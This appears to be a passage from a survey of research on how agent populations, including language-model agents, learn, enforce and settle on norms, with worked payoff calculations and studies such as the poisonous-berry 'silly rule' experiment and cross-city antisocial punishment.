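Agents can also learn a rule by noticing what others refrain from doing. The agents that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, built assume that everyone around them follows the same rules. Each starts with a list of 68 candidate rules, such as "don't move onto a neighbour's land if there is an apple there", and gives each a probability of 5%. It then updates these probabilities after every action it sees:

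P(rule | action) ∝ P(action | rule) × P(rule)

When an agent walks around a neighbour's apple that it could have eaten, the detour is evidence for the rule. If such a detour is five times as likely when the rule exists as when it doesn't, one detour raises the rule's probability from 5% to 21%, and four raise it to 97%. In the first experiment, the learner began to obey a rule when its probability reached 95%. When planning, the learner counted breaking a rule it believed in as a loss of 1 point, the value of an apple. The agents therefore needed no punishment to make them obey, and the experiments included none.

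A newcomer that watched three experienced agents learned most of their five rules within 300 time steps, while earlier reinforcement learners had needed millions. But the others followed only about a third of the rules it adopted. For example, it inferred that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% dirty, but the others just kept cleaning the river before it got that dirty.

The five rules raised total reward and kept more of the orchards alive, but the researchers had chosen them. When three agents started without rules, they converged on shared ones, many of them silly. A ban on moving while facing east appears to have emerged in 6 of the 13 runs. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan attribute this to the built-in penalty for breaking a rule, which sustains useless rules as well as useful ones. They expect better norms from agents that are more strategic about which rules to follow.

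Later work has mostly used language models to infer the rules. In *Normative Modules* (2024), agents in a simulated farming community learned from their neighbours' criticism which institution's rulings to follow when choosing a crop. The researchers told the agents that the community did better if everyone grew the same crop, but the simulation did not include this benefit. The agents could therefore follow the right institution without making anyone better off.

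*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 50 deliberately arbitrary rules, such as which door to leave by or what shape of queue to form. A language-model agent spent 200 time steps among scripted agents in a simulated café, shop or similar place. A red cross appeared on any agent that broke the hidden rule. The language-model agent then had to complete its errands without breaking the rule. Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, succeeded in 55% of trials. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44%, but in 91% when the researchers told it the rule, so its main difficulty was working out the rule.

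The models learned most from their own penalties, less from other agents' penalties and hardly anything from seeing agents obey. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other social groups. It saw 173 unpunished moves that contradicted this belief, but revised it only when it was penalized itself. A public record of sanctions would be less useful to such an agent than to Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier, which learns from everyone's encounters. Li and colleagues scored the models mainly on completing their errands and obeying the rule, and reported the other agents' rewards only as a secondary measure.

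### Punishing what harms the punisher

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, May 2026) introduces a method that links punishment to harm. Each agent trains a predictor to identify which of another agent's actions would most reduce its own reward in a given situation. The predictor assigns each possible action a probability, and any action with an above-average probability counts as defection. The agent punishes defections in proportion to this probability, with full punishment for the action that has the highest. If four actions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is 0.25, so the agent punishes the first at full strength and the second at 60%. The agent also checks whether the target's defections have become less frequent, and punishes less often if they have not.

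In the experiments, a punisher usually loses as much as its target. But the agents do not choose whether to accept this loss, because a formula sets the punishment and they learn only how to behave in the game. They therefore cannot leave punishment to others, which is called second-order free riding.

The researchers analysed a public goods game in which five players each have 1 unit, and the pot is tripled and split equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of the unit, a loss of 0.4. If the other four players each fine a free rider δ, contributing is the better choice when 4δ > 0.4, or δ > 0.1. The simulated agents needed somewhat larger fines, and they cooperated fully at every tested cost of punishing once δ reached 0.3.

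Tang and colleagues then tested the method in four more complex games, running each five times. In the Coin Game, an agent can gain 1 point by taking its partner's coin, but the partner loses 2. In the snowdrift game, an agent that clears a pile of snow loses 4 points, and all four agents gain 6. The stag hunt rewards agents for hunting together. In the foraging game, some agents can take forbidden berries, which permanently reduces the value of everyone else's. The table shows the group's total reward from each game.

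| Game | Full method | Untrained predictor | Always punishes defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 24.6 | 0.0 | 24.6 |
| Snowdrift | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Stag hunt | 19.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Foraging | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

The trained predictor was essential, but adjusting how often to punish made almost no difference when all the agents used the method, because they soon stopped defecting. The adjustment did help against opponents that the researchers had programmed to defect whether or not they were punished, since punishing them wasted points. The reported point totals appear to exclude the points agents gave up to punish others, so they show how much the agents gained from cooperating but not how much they had left after punishing.

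Tang and colleagues also tested a method that gives agents a bonus for punishing in line with the group. They call it CNM, but cite a related 2022 design by Yaman and colleagues rather than the original Classifier Norm Model. In the Coin Game, both agents ended up punishing every action to earn the bonus, and neither learned to collect coins. A bonus for agreement can apparently keep agents from learning to pursue the game's own rewards, at least in a group of two.

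The adaptive method has a different weakness, which is that it defines defection only by harm to the punisher. This works well in the Coin Game, where taking a partner's coin reduces the partner's reward by more than it increases the taker's. But if rival shops' pricing programs used this method, they could classify a competitor's discount as defection because it would reduce their own rewards, even though customers would benefit.

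## What decides which norm a group settles on

When punishment could sustain many different norms, the one a group settles on depends on where its members start and how they change their behaviour. The berry-eating agents that settled on blue did so because of early accidents. Agents may also copy what most others do or what the agents with the highest rewards do, and a group may copy the norms of a more successful group. Any of these processes can leave a group with a norm that gives every member a lower reward than another norm would.

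### A choice between two norms

Suppose agents meet in pairs at random, and each follows either norm A or norm B. Two A-followers earn 4 points each, and two B-followers earn 3 each. When an A-follower meets a B-follower, the A-follower earns 0 and the B-follower earns 2. Everyone would be better off if the whole group followed A, but an agent does badly by following A when most others follow B.

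If a share x of the group follows A, the average payoffs are:

A-follower: 4x + 0(1 − x) = 4x

B-follower: 2x + 3(1 − x) = 3 − x

A gives a higher payoff than B when 4x > 3 − x, or x > 3/5. If agents switch to whichever norm currently gives the higher payoff, they all end up with A when more than 60% start with it, and with B when fewer do.

Now suppose each side fines the other f points whenever they mismatch. An A-follower loses an average of f(1 − x), and a B-follower loses fx. A then pays more when

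4x − f(1 − x) > 3 − x − fx

which rearranges to x > (3 + f) / (5 + 2f). As f grows, this threshold approaches one half, because avoiding fines becomes more important than anything the norms themselves pay. With heavy punishment on both sides, the majority's norm wins whatever it pays.

If only B-followers punish, following A has the higher expected payoff when 4x − f(1 − x) > 3 − x, which simplifies to x > (3 + f) / (5 + f). If only A-followers punish, the threshold for x is 3 / (5 + f).

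| Fine per mismatch | Share A needs if both sides punish | If only B-followers punish | If only A-followers punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 57% | 67% | 50% |
| 5 | 53% | 80% | 30% |
| 20 | 51% | 92% | 12% |

These figures assume that punishers lose nothing by imposing a fine. If a punisher loses k points and both sides punish, each agent loses f + k in every mismatch, which has the same effect as a larger fine. If only B-followers punish, the punisher's loss makes B less attractive, so with a fine of 5 and k = 1, A needs 73% instead of 80%.

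Which norm wins depends heavily on early chance. If 100 agents each pick a norm by tossing a coin, A starts with the more than 60 followers it needs only about 2% of the time. Fines of 5 on both sides raise A's chance of winning to 24%, so punishment helps the better norm in this case. But punishment can also hurt the better norm. If B-followers earned 0 instead of 2 from a mismatch, A would need only 43% of the group and would win from a random start 93% of the time. The same fines would reduce that to 69%.

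### The safer norm and the better norm

Game theorists call A payoff dominant, because everyone earns more when all follow A than when all follow B. B is risk dominant, meaning it is the better choice for an agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to follow either norm. Such an agent expects to earn an average of 2 points by following A and 2.5 by following B. Equal fines reduce both averages by the same amount, so B stays risk dominant however large the fines are. If only A-followers punish, A becomes risk dominant once the fine exceeds 1 point.

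Two 1993 papers examined what happens over the long run if agents occasionally experiment or make mistakes. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob studied a fixed population in which more successful strategies spread but agents keep making occasional random changes. In H. Peyton Young's *The Evolution of Conventions*, players choose their best response to a sample of what others did in the past, and sometimes err. Both models predict that when errors are rare, a group choosing between two norms like these will spend almost all its time at the risk-dominant one. Young found that this need not hold with more than two options.

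Sandholm's *History Independent Prediction in Evolutionary Game Theory* (1998) gives a simple version of the argument. In each round, every agent has a small chance of trying the other norm, and then all the agents adopt whichever norm pays more. Suppose ten agents choose between A and B, and each experiments 10% of the time. The group leaves B only if at least seven agents experiment at once, which happens about once in 110,000 rounds. It leaves A if at least five do, which happens about once in 612 rounds. The group therefore follows B 99.4% of the time, even though all ten would earn more under A.

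In larger groups, the predicted switch to the risk-dominant norm may take too long to matter. Sandholm considered 200 agents that could reach that norm if just over a third of them experimented at once. With the same 10% chance of experimenting, the first switch would take an average of 6.6 × 10¹⁸ rounds, so a group of that size will in practice keep the first norm that takes hold.

Norms change much faster when agents deal only with their neighbours. Suppose the agents stand in a ring, and each meets only the two beside it. An agent with one neighbour of each kind earns 4 points by following A and 5 by following B. Two adjacent B-followers are therefore enough to convert the whole ring, because their neighbours switch, then the next neighbours, and so on. In a ring of twelve agents, this takes five rounds. Equal fines do not prevent it, because an agent with one neighbour of each kind loses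 f whichever norm it follows.

Sandholm also discusses agents that can follow both norms for a slightly lower payoff, using whichever one their partner uses. An agent between an A-follower and a B-follower will then learn both, which allows its B-following neighbour to change to A without losing a partner. If the loss in payoff is small enough, the group settles on the better norm in the long run. A language-model agent could probably follow both norms with little loss, but punishment for being seen to use the other side's norm would increase that loss.

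The long-run results also depend on how agents make mistakes. As *Coalitional stochastic stability* explains, Bergin and Lipman proved in 1996 that any stable norm can prevail in the long run under some choice of mistake rates. Most of these models assume that agents err independently. Agents running the same language model may misread a situation in the same way, so many of them could quite easily switch norms at once, which would be almost impossible if they erred independently.

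### Copying the majority or the successful

Agents need not work out which norm pays more, since they can copy one another. Henrich and Boyd combine two kinds of copying in one equation for the change in p, the share of agents that follow a norm:

Δp = p(1 − p) × [(1 − α) × β × D + α × (2p − 1)]

D is how much more the norm's followers earn than the others, and β scales this difference to stay between −1 and 1. The first term in the brackets represents copying the successful. The second represents conformity, which has weight α, and is positive only when more than half of the group follows the norm.

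In the example without fines, D for norm A is 5p − 3 and β is 1/3, so A spreads if p > 3 / (5 + α). The threshold is 60% with no conformity. With α = 0.5 it falls to 54.5%, the same as with fines of 3 on both sides. Conformity and mutual punishment thus affect the choice of norm in the same way, by favouring the majority and making the payoffs matter less.

Agents that copy their most successful peers do not reliably settle on A either. In an evenly split group, B-followers earn 2.5 points and A-followers earn 2, so these agents copy B-followers. A's advantage appears only once most of the group has adopted it.

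The evidence on how much people conform is mixed. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, reviewed the research and found rather weak support for widespread conformity, especially in cooperation games. Players more often copied whoever earned most, which tended to reduce cooperation because the highest earners were the most selfish. Even strong conformity would not necessarily promote cooperation. *Why humans might help strangers* cites mathematical models in which conformity undermines helping, which makes sense if helpers start out as a minority.

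The Classifier Norm Model gives learning agents a bonus for agreement, a form of conformity that applies to punishment rather than to the punished behaviour.

### Norms that follow a signal

Under some norms, different agents do different things in response to a shared signal, as drivers do at a traffic light. Puelma Touzel treats such norms as correlated equilibria, in which no agent gains by ignoring its signal, given what the signal indicates about the others' actions.

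In one version of the traffic game, two drivers earn 3 points each if both stop. If only one stops, that driver earns 1 and the other earns 3.5. If both go, they crash and earn 0. Without a light, the drivers can settle into an equilibrium where each stops at random two thirds of the time and earns 2.33 points on average.

A light that always sends exactly one driver through would earn them slightly less, 2.25 on average. They do better, at 2.63, if the light stops both half the time and otherwise lets one through. But it cannot stop both much more often than that, because a driver facing a red light would then know that the other was probably stopped too, and would do better by going.

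Puelma Touzel also modelled how such a norm spreads, with each norm becoming more common when its followers did better than average. Drivers could obey the light, do the opposite, always go, or ignore the light and stop at random. When the light showed red to both drivers half the time, obeying it became the norm from almost every starting mix. When it did so only a fifth of the time, a good share of starting mixes led to the opposite norm, in which red means go. Red and green are then nearly interchangeable, so chance early on has more influence over what each comes to mean. A designer who controls the signal can therefore affect which norm the group settles on without punishing anyone. Puelma Touzel suggests that agents could use one another's recent behaviour as the signal.

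### Competition between groups

Even if chance decides the norm within each group, better norms might spread because groups that have them do better. A group that follows A earns 4 points per agent, and a group that follows B earns 3. Henrich and Boyd acknowledge that their model gives no reason to expect groups to settle on cooperation rather than non-cooperation. They rely on competition between groups to favour cooperation, because successful groups may grow faster, win wars or attract imitators.

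Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed the last possibility in their 2002 paper *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*. They found that if people sometimes imitate successful people in neighbouring groups, a beneficial norm can spread quickly under plausible conditions. Groups can also combine good norms that arose in different places.

The two-norm example shows how much contact this might take. Suppose agents in a B-group compare themselves with others and switch norms at a rate proportional to how much more the other agent earns. A share m of these comparisons are with agents from an A-group, who earn 4. If p is A's share of the B-group, A grows in proportion to

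(1 − p) × [(1 − m) × p × (5p − 3) + m × (1 + p)]

The first term in the square brackets is the effect of comparisons within the group, which work against A until 60% of the group follows it. The second is the effect of comparisons with the A-group. A can spread from nothing to the whole group only if m is above about 26%. If the B-group's members fine anyone 5 points for following A, the threshold rises to 54%. Punishment therefore makes it harder for a better norm from a neighbouring group to replace a worse one.

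Migration can eliminate the better norm, A. If an A-group and a B-group of equal size swap half of their members at random, half of each group then follows A, which is below the 60% that A needs, so both groups end up with B. If they swap less than 40%, each group keeps its norm. Groups need enough contact to learn from one another, but not so much migration that they become one group.

Migration by choice is more promising. In their 2006 experiment *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach had people play a public goods game for 30 rounds. Before each round, players chose between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group without sanctions. Only about a third chose the group with sanctions at first, but by the end almost everyone was in it, contributing nearly everything they had. However, contributions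 benefited everyone in this game, and players could see what people in both groups earned. The experiment did not test whether people would also leave a group that punished them for breaking a useless rule.

Competition between groups can also affect whom people punish. In *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, Rebers and Koopmans (2012) found that people punished defectors more when their group was competing with another, but did not punish cooperators more. This is some evidence that competition directs punishment towards useful targets.

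Competition between groups may not reliably select good norms. It needs groups that differ and norms that spread at different rates, as *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* points out. It is also weaker when groups compete mainly with similar neighbours, because a cooperative group then has mostly cooperative rivals, which are harder to beat. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* calls this a cancellation effect and concludes that it makes costly cooperation harder to evolve, though not impossible.

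*Interethnic Interaction, Strategic Bargaining Power, and the Dynamics of Cultural Norms* notes that people who imitate a successful group can adopt any of its norms, including one that did nothing for its success. If a group of agents prospers because its field is fertile, its neighbours might copy its habit of walking around the field before eating. Copying a group's stated rules is also unreliable. Smith reports that Mukogodo parents in Kenya say they prefer sons but invest more in their daughters. The stated preference is apparently a norm borrowed from higher-status neighbours.

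Finally, competition between groups favors norms that help a group outdo its rivals, whether or not they make everyone better off. A norm of raiding other groups' fields, for example, could spread even if it reduced the total harvest.

### Variation among language-model agents

Groups of agents that run the same language model may all settle on the same norm, in which case competition between groups can't change which norm prevails. Suppose 20 separate groups of 100 agents choose between A and B without fines. If every agent is equally likely to start with A or B, there is about a 30% chance that at least one group reaches A, which could then spread to the others. But if the shared model makes each agent start with A only 40% of the time, the chance that any given group reaches A is less than 1 in 50,000. If agents start with A 70% of the time, about 98% of groups reach it without any competition.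 A modest bias in the model can therefore affect the outcome more than competition between groups does.

Testing agents one at a time may not reveal such a leaning. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli paired language-model agents at random and rewarded them for choosing the same name from a list. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters, but whole populations came to agree on one name. Some names won much more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference at the start, so the bias came from the interactions. The game had no punishment, and no name was better for the group than another.

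Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tested a setting closer to competition over norms in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Agents could give away some of their resources, and the recipient got twice what the donor gave. After each generation, the agents with the most resources survived, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before forming their own. Groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations and did better still when agents could spend some of their resources to punish others. Groups running GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash did not benefit from punishment.

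Runs with the same model also turned out differently, so a shared base model does not remove all variation. But the differences between models were large, and selection among mixed groups might mostly favour one company's model over another's. The experiment did not test whether a better group's norms would displace a worse group's, because the survivors were individual agents, not whole groups.

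Written advice can also carry norms between generations of people. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Baum and Richerson (2025) had successive groups of ten students play a public goods game in which punishment worked better the more players joined in. Hearing the previous group's advice read aloud helped later groups learn to coordinate their punishment of defectors. Language-model agents could pass on advice similarly, and different advice might give groups the variation that their shared model doesn't provide. Designers could preserve that variation by keeping some groups apart for a while before they compare results.

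## What enforcement costs and when a pointless rule helps

A designer who compares groups of agents only by how much they cooperate could easily pick the wrong one. Punishment usually takes reward from both the punisher and the target, so it can raise contributions and still lower earnings, as it did in the experiments by Alsobay and colleagues. In some simulations, however, pointless rules have made groups better off, even though agents give up reward to enforce them.

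### How much punishment maximises welfare

In *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) asked how much an outside institution should spend on punishing defectors or rewarding cooperators. In the simpler of their two games, N agents meet in pairs. A cooperator gives up c to give its partner a larger benefit b, and a defector gives nothing. The institution spends θ on punishing each defector, which reduces the defector's payoff by âθ, where â is the punishment's efficiency. Agents tend to copy others that earn more.

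When i agents cooperate, the population's welfare is

i(b − c) − (N − i)(1 + â)θ

The first term is the gain from cooperation. The second is what the institution spends on the defectors plus what the defectors lose.

Cooperation follows a different formula. If agents rarely try a new strategy, the share of time that the population spends fully cooperating is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(N − 1)(âθ − k)))

Here k = c + b/(N − 1) is how much more an agent earns by defecting, and β measures how strongly differences in payoff affect copying. This share rises with every increase in θ, so an institution that aimed only to maximize cooperation would always punish more. But the extra cooperation soon becomes negligible. With 100 agents and β = 10, the share is 50% when the penalty equals k and 99% when it exceeds k by only 0.005.

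Nguyen and colleagues prove that the punishment that maximises welfare is either zero or, when agents respond strongly to payoffs, close to k/â, which just cancels the advantage of defecting. In their simulations it was often zero, and it was typically positive only when cooperation was extremely productive, as in an example where b is 25 times c.

A calculation with 100 agents and â = 0.6 shows why. If b is 5 and c is 0.2, punishment that cancels the advantage of defecting destroys 0.67 points per defector, while each cooperator adds 4.8, so the population is better off than with no cooperation and no punishment once 13 agents cooperate. If b is 2 and c is 1, the punishment destroys 2.72 points per defector and each cooperator adds only 1, so at least 74 agents must cooperate for the population to be better off.

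However, Nguyen and colleagues maximise a total that covers only the periods when some agents cooperate and others defect. It leaves out the benefits of a successful threat, which come when everyone cooperates and the institution has nobody to punish. Their results therefore describe the cost of changing a population's behaviour better than the cost of maintaining it.

The same omission affects their comparison of punishments with rewards. They find that, for the same spending per target, rewards produce more welfare than equally efficient punishments unless both are very inefficient. With 100 agents, rewards do better once about 9% of the spending reaches the recipient. But an institution has to keep paying rewards after everyone cooperates. If it spends 0.42 points on each cooperator and only 60% arrives, it loses 0.17 points per agent every round. With punishment, it spends only on monitoring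 as long as everyone cooperates.

For rewards, Nguyen and colleagues also compared the spending that maximises welfare with the lowest spending that reaches a target level of cooperation, and the two often differed substantially. When a reward was worth more to the recipient than it cost, welfare tended to be highest when the institution spent more than the target required. If much of the reward was lost before it reached the recipient, meeting a demanding target could require spending more than was good for the population.

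### Punishing near cooperators

Punishers may be able to save effort by choosing where to punish hardest. In *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025) simulated agents on a grid that played public goods games in overlapping groups of five. Some agents imposed a fixed fine on every defector. In one set of simulations, others doubled both the fine and their own cost in groups where at least half the members cooperated. In another set, they did so in groups where fewer than half cooperated.

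Contributions grew by a factor of 2.5, and a punisher normally lost 0.4 points by fining a defector. Defectors stopped dominating at a basic fine of 0.46 when punishers were harsher in cooperative groups, but it took a fine of 0.54 when punishers were harsher in uncooperative groups. Lee and colleagues present this 15% difference as an advantage over uniform punishment, but both figures come from punishment that varied with how cooperative the group was.

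A lone punisher among four defectors loses 3.2 points per game if it doubles its fines, and any agent it converts is still surrounded by defectors. With only one defector in the group, the punisher loses 0.8 points and the converted agent has cooperative neighbours. Harsh punishment therefore works best along the border between cooperators and defectors, and each conversion there moves the border outwards.

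A lower basic fine does not necessarily reduce enforcement costs, because some punishers double it. Lee and colleagues report which strategies survived but not the agents' total reward, though the effect on welfare is clear in one pair of runs with a basic fine of 0.5. Harsher punishment in cooperative groups eliminated the defectors, so every agent earned 1.5 points per game and nobody paid fines. Harsher punishment in uncooperative groups left only defectors, which earned nothing. If the majority followed a harmful norm, however, punishing more harshly when most agents comply would direct the heaviest fines at the few that still resisted.

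### Short games and long games

Punishment is more likely to leave a group better off overall when the group stays together for a long time. Two experiments with people, both published in 2008, seem to conflict on whether it has any net benefit. In *Winners Don't Punish*, Anna Dreber, David Rand, Drew Fudenberg and Martin Nowak had pairs play a repeated game in which each player could cooperate, defect, or give up 1 unit to take 4 from the other. The option to punish increased cooperation but not average earnings, and the players who earned the most tended not to use it.

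In *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment*, Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared public goods games of 10 and 50 rounds. Ten rounds were too few for groups to recover their early losses from punishing, but over 50 rounds, groups that could punish clearly earned more than groups that could not. The groups that could punish kept cooperating and seldom had to punish anyone, so the early losses mattered less.

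The experiments also differed in design. *When Punishment Pays* points out that players in the paired game could punish only in place of cooperating, whereas in most experiments they decide whether to punish after choosing whether to cooperate. Players in a pair also have less need for punishment, because they can retaliate by refusing to cooperate. In a larger group, refusing to cooperate would hurt cooperators and free riders alike. The low earnings of punishers in pairs also don't prove that punishing made them poorer, since players with uncooperative partners had more reason to punish and less chance of earning much.

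In the public goods example from the first section, the group recovered the 24 tokens lost to punishment after two rounds if the free rider reformed. If only one punished free rider in four reformed, the average gain would be 3 tokens a round, and the group would need eight rounds to recover the loss.

### Using silly rules to see who punishes

Agents may not stay that long if they doubt that others will punish those who wrong them. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, argue that silly rules can help by letting agents see whether enforcement works. One example comes from the Awá, a people in Brazil whose men use only dark feathers on their arrows. When one man used bright feathers, the others mocked him. Anyone who saw this could learn that people still enforced the group's rules, without anyone having to be robbed or injured.

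Simulations tested the idea in groups of 100 agents that met in pairs. In each meeting, one agent was a potential victim and the other a bystander. An outsider broke the rule unless the bystander was a punisher. Under an important rule, the victim gained 1 point if the outsider obeyed and lost 1 if not. Under a silly rule, the victim's score did not change. In every meeting, punishers signalled that they would punish, which slightly lowered their score. Any agent could leave the group for good and earn 0 from then on. Leaving aside the loss from signalling, staying in the group earned more than 0 on average only if more than half of the members were punishers.

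Each agent estimated the share of punishers by adding the punishers and non-punishers it had met to starting counts that stood for past experience. A confident agent started with counts of 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers, and an uncertain one with 1.2 and 0.8, so both first estimated that 60% were punishers. Meeting one non-punisher lowered the confident agent's estimate only to 59%, but it lowered the uncertain agent's to 40%, low enough that staying looked like a mistake.

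Silly rules gave agents more evidence about how many members were punishers without exposing them to more harm, because the simulation added meetings involving silly rules to the important ones instead of replacing them. If nine meetings in ten involve a silly rule, an agent observes ten partners for every important meeting. When 60% of members are punishers, an uncertain agent has a 40% chance of estimating that fewer than half are punishers after one meeting, but a 17% chance after ten.

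When signalling was only a small burden on agents, about 75% of the groups in which nine meetings in ten involved silly rules still existed after 250 important meetings per agent, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. The researchers then lowered the true share of punishers to 40%, so agents did better by leaving. Groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, sparing their members further losses.

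The extra meetings were harmful when agents were already confident that the group had enough punishers. A punisher in such a group gained an average of 0.1 points per important meeting, before signalling. If it also had nine silly meetings for each important one, and each signal deducted 0.02 points, it lost 0.2 points to signalling over the ten meetings and would have done better to leave. Groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly when signals deducted that much.

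The argument depends on the same agents punishing breaches of both important and silly rules, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume in their simulation. If people mocked bright feathers but ignored theft, the mockery would falsely reassure potential victims. The researchers also ask whether large numbers of machines that ignore silly rules, such as self-driving cars among human drivers, could make it harder for people to judge how well their rules are working.

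### The poisonous berry experiment

The agents in those groups already knew how to punish. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) examined whether a silly rule could help agents that had to learn to punish from scratch. It is the published version of their 2020 study. The researchers trained populations of 12 agents, with eight at a time playing episodes of 1,000 time steps. Berries came in 24 colours, one of them poisonous, and were plentiful enough that agents did not have to compete for them.

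Each population lived under one of three sets of rules:

| Condition | Taboo berries | Populations |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | None | 5 |
| Important rule | The poisonous berry | 15 |
| Silly rule | The poisonous berry and one harmless berry | 15 |

Only the others could see the colour that marked an offender, and it disappeared when one of them hit the offender with the beam. The payoffs were as follows:

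| Event | Agent that acts | Target | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a berry | +4 | – | +4 |
| Eating a berry while poisoned | +1 | – | +1 |
| Hitting a marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Hitting an unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |

Without a taboo, the delay kept the agents from learning to avoid the poison. Once they had learned to avoid it under the taboo, the group earned more than it did without rules, even counting the losses from punishment.

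Adding the silly rule made agents avoid the poison even better than the important rule alone did, and for part of the training it also raised the collective return. Köster and colleagues divided the training into ten equal periods and found a significantly higher return in the fourth, fifth and sixth (p = 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022). The differences in the fourth and fifth periods remained significant after correction for ten comparisons. The other seven periods showed no significant difference.

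The 2020 preprint has the same payoffs and test results but places the advantage in the third to fifth periods. A later draft, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), does too, although it labels one of the tests as the sixth. The difference may come from counting the periods from zero, and it does not affect the conclusion that the advantage was temporary.

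### Learning to punish through practice

Köster and colleagues attribute the benefit to a difference between punishing and obeying. To punish, an agent has to learn to recognise a marked agent, chase it and aim the beam, and these skills are the same whichever taboo the target broke. Obeying requires learning about each forbidden berry separately. A second taboo therefore gives agents more practice at punishing, which helps them teach one another to avoid the poison.

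The payoffs explain why practice matters so much early on. An agent gains 15 points by hitting a marked agent and loses 20 by hitting an unmarked one, so firing gains points on average only if the target has more than a 57% chance of being marked. An untrained agent can't tell marked agents from unmarked ones. If 20% of the agents around it are marked, it loses an average of 13 points per hit and may learn to stop firing before it discovers that some hits earn points. If 40% are marked, it loses an average of only 6 points per hit, and twice as many of its hits earn points.

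The agents first learned to hit unmarked agents less often, then got better at hitting marked ones, and only later ate fewer taboo berries. Agents with two taboos broke the rules more at first and punished one another more. Later they ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with one taboo, even though they had twice as many to avoid.

The researchers tested what individual agents had learned by placing each one in a room that contained only a berry or a marked agent. Agents trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish the marked agent and more reluctant to approach the poisonous berry. Since nothing else was in the room, they could not have been reacting to what other agents were doing.

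Comparisons between populations give weaker support. Under the important rule alone, populations that punished more in the first fifth of training spent much less time poisoned in the second fifth (r = −0.79). With the silly rule, the correlation was −0.39 and not significant; it was −0.50 in the 2021 draft. All the populations with the silly rule punished a lot early on, which may have left too little variation for a strong correlation.

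The silly rule stopped raising the collective return once groups with only the important rule had also become good at punishing. Extra practice at punishing then helped less, but agents with both rules still had to avoid a harmless berry and punish those that ate it. They still spent less time poisoned, but this no longer gave their group a higher return. In the 2021 draft, Köster and colleagues suggest that the agents may also have moved more slowly to avoid forbidden berries. They warn that such drawbacks are a strong argument against the usefulness of silly rules in the real world.

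### When a punishment pays for itself

Because the payoffs are fixed, we can calculate when a punishment benefits the group. Hitting a marked agent lowers the group's total by 20 points. Poison lowers the value of each later berry by 3 points, so the punishment leaves the group better off if it prevents a poisoning that would have spoiled at least seven berries. Hitting an unmarked agent lowers the total by 55 points, a loss that would take 19 unspoiled berries to offset, and doesn't teach the target which berry to avoid.

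The group loses 135 points from four correct punishments and one mistaken one, so together they must save at least 45 berries to be worthwhile. Without the mistaken one, the four correct punishments would need to save only 27.

The silly rule adds to the group's losses. If half of all correct punishments are for eating the harmless berry, the group loses 40 points for each punishment for eating the poisonous one. That punishment then has to save 14 berries instead of seven to make up for the loss, unless practice with the harmless berry makes later enforcement more effective. Early in training, better enforcement can prevent many poisonings, but a skilled group gains little from still punishing agents for eating the harmless berry.

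The benefit of the important rule depends on when an agent eats the poisonous berry. Eating one early in an episode can spoil hundreds of steps of foraging. Eating one in the last 100 steps does no harm, because the episode ends before the poison takes effect, but other agents can still punish the agent that ate it.

Agents will obey either taboo if enforcement is reliable enough. A berry is worth 4 points and a hit takes away 35, so a healthy agent does better by leaving a taboo berry alone if the chance of being hit for eating it is more than about 11%.

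### How far the result extends

The experiment does not show that agents would invent useful taboos. The researchers chose the forbidden berries, marked every offender correctly and, as they acknowledge, gave agents a large reward for punishing. Agents that had to work out whom to punish, as those of Vinitsky and colleagues did, might practise punishing the wrong targets. The populations were also small, and the experiment tested only one silly rule. It did not test whether a group could drop that rule once its members had learned to punish and still keep most of the benefit.

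The agents also gave up little for the extra practice, because food was plentiful and the silly rule excluded only one of the 23 safe kinds of berry. A taboo on a berry that cured the poison would have given them just as much practice at punishing, but they would have learned to avoid the cure.

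## Punishment aimed at the wrong agents

In the poisonous berry experiment, the simulation changed an offender's colour, so the other agents could always see whom to punish. Most groups have no such marker, so their members must judge for themselves who has broken a rule, and some may gain by punishing members who obey it. If obeying doesn't protect an agent from punishment, even a norm that would benefit everyone can fail.

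### Antisocial punishment in 16 cities

People in some societies punish contributors about as harshly as free riders. Herrmann and colleagues found this by having 1,120 students in 16 cities play the public goods game with and without the option to punish. The students were similar in age and social background, so those factors are less likely to explain the results.

Students in every city punished free riders by similar amounts. Antisocial punishment, meaning punishment of people who contributed at least as much as the punisher, varied far more. It was rarest in Boston and most common in Muscat and Athens. The table shows average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in six of the cities.

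| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
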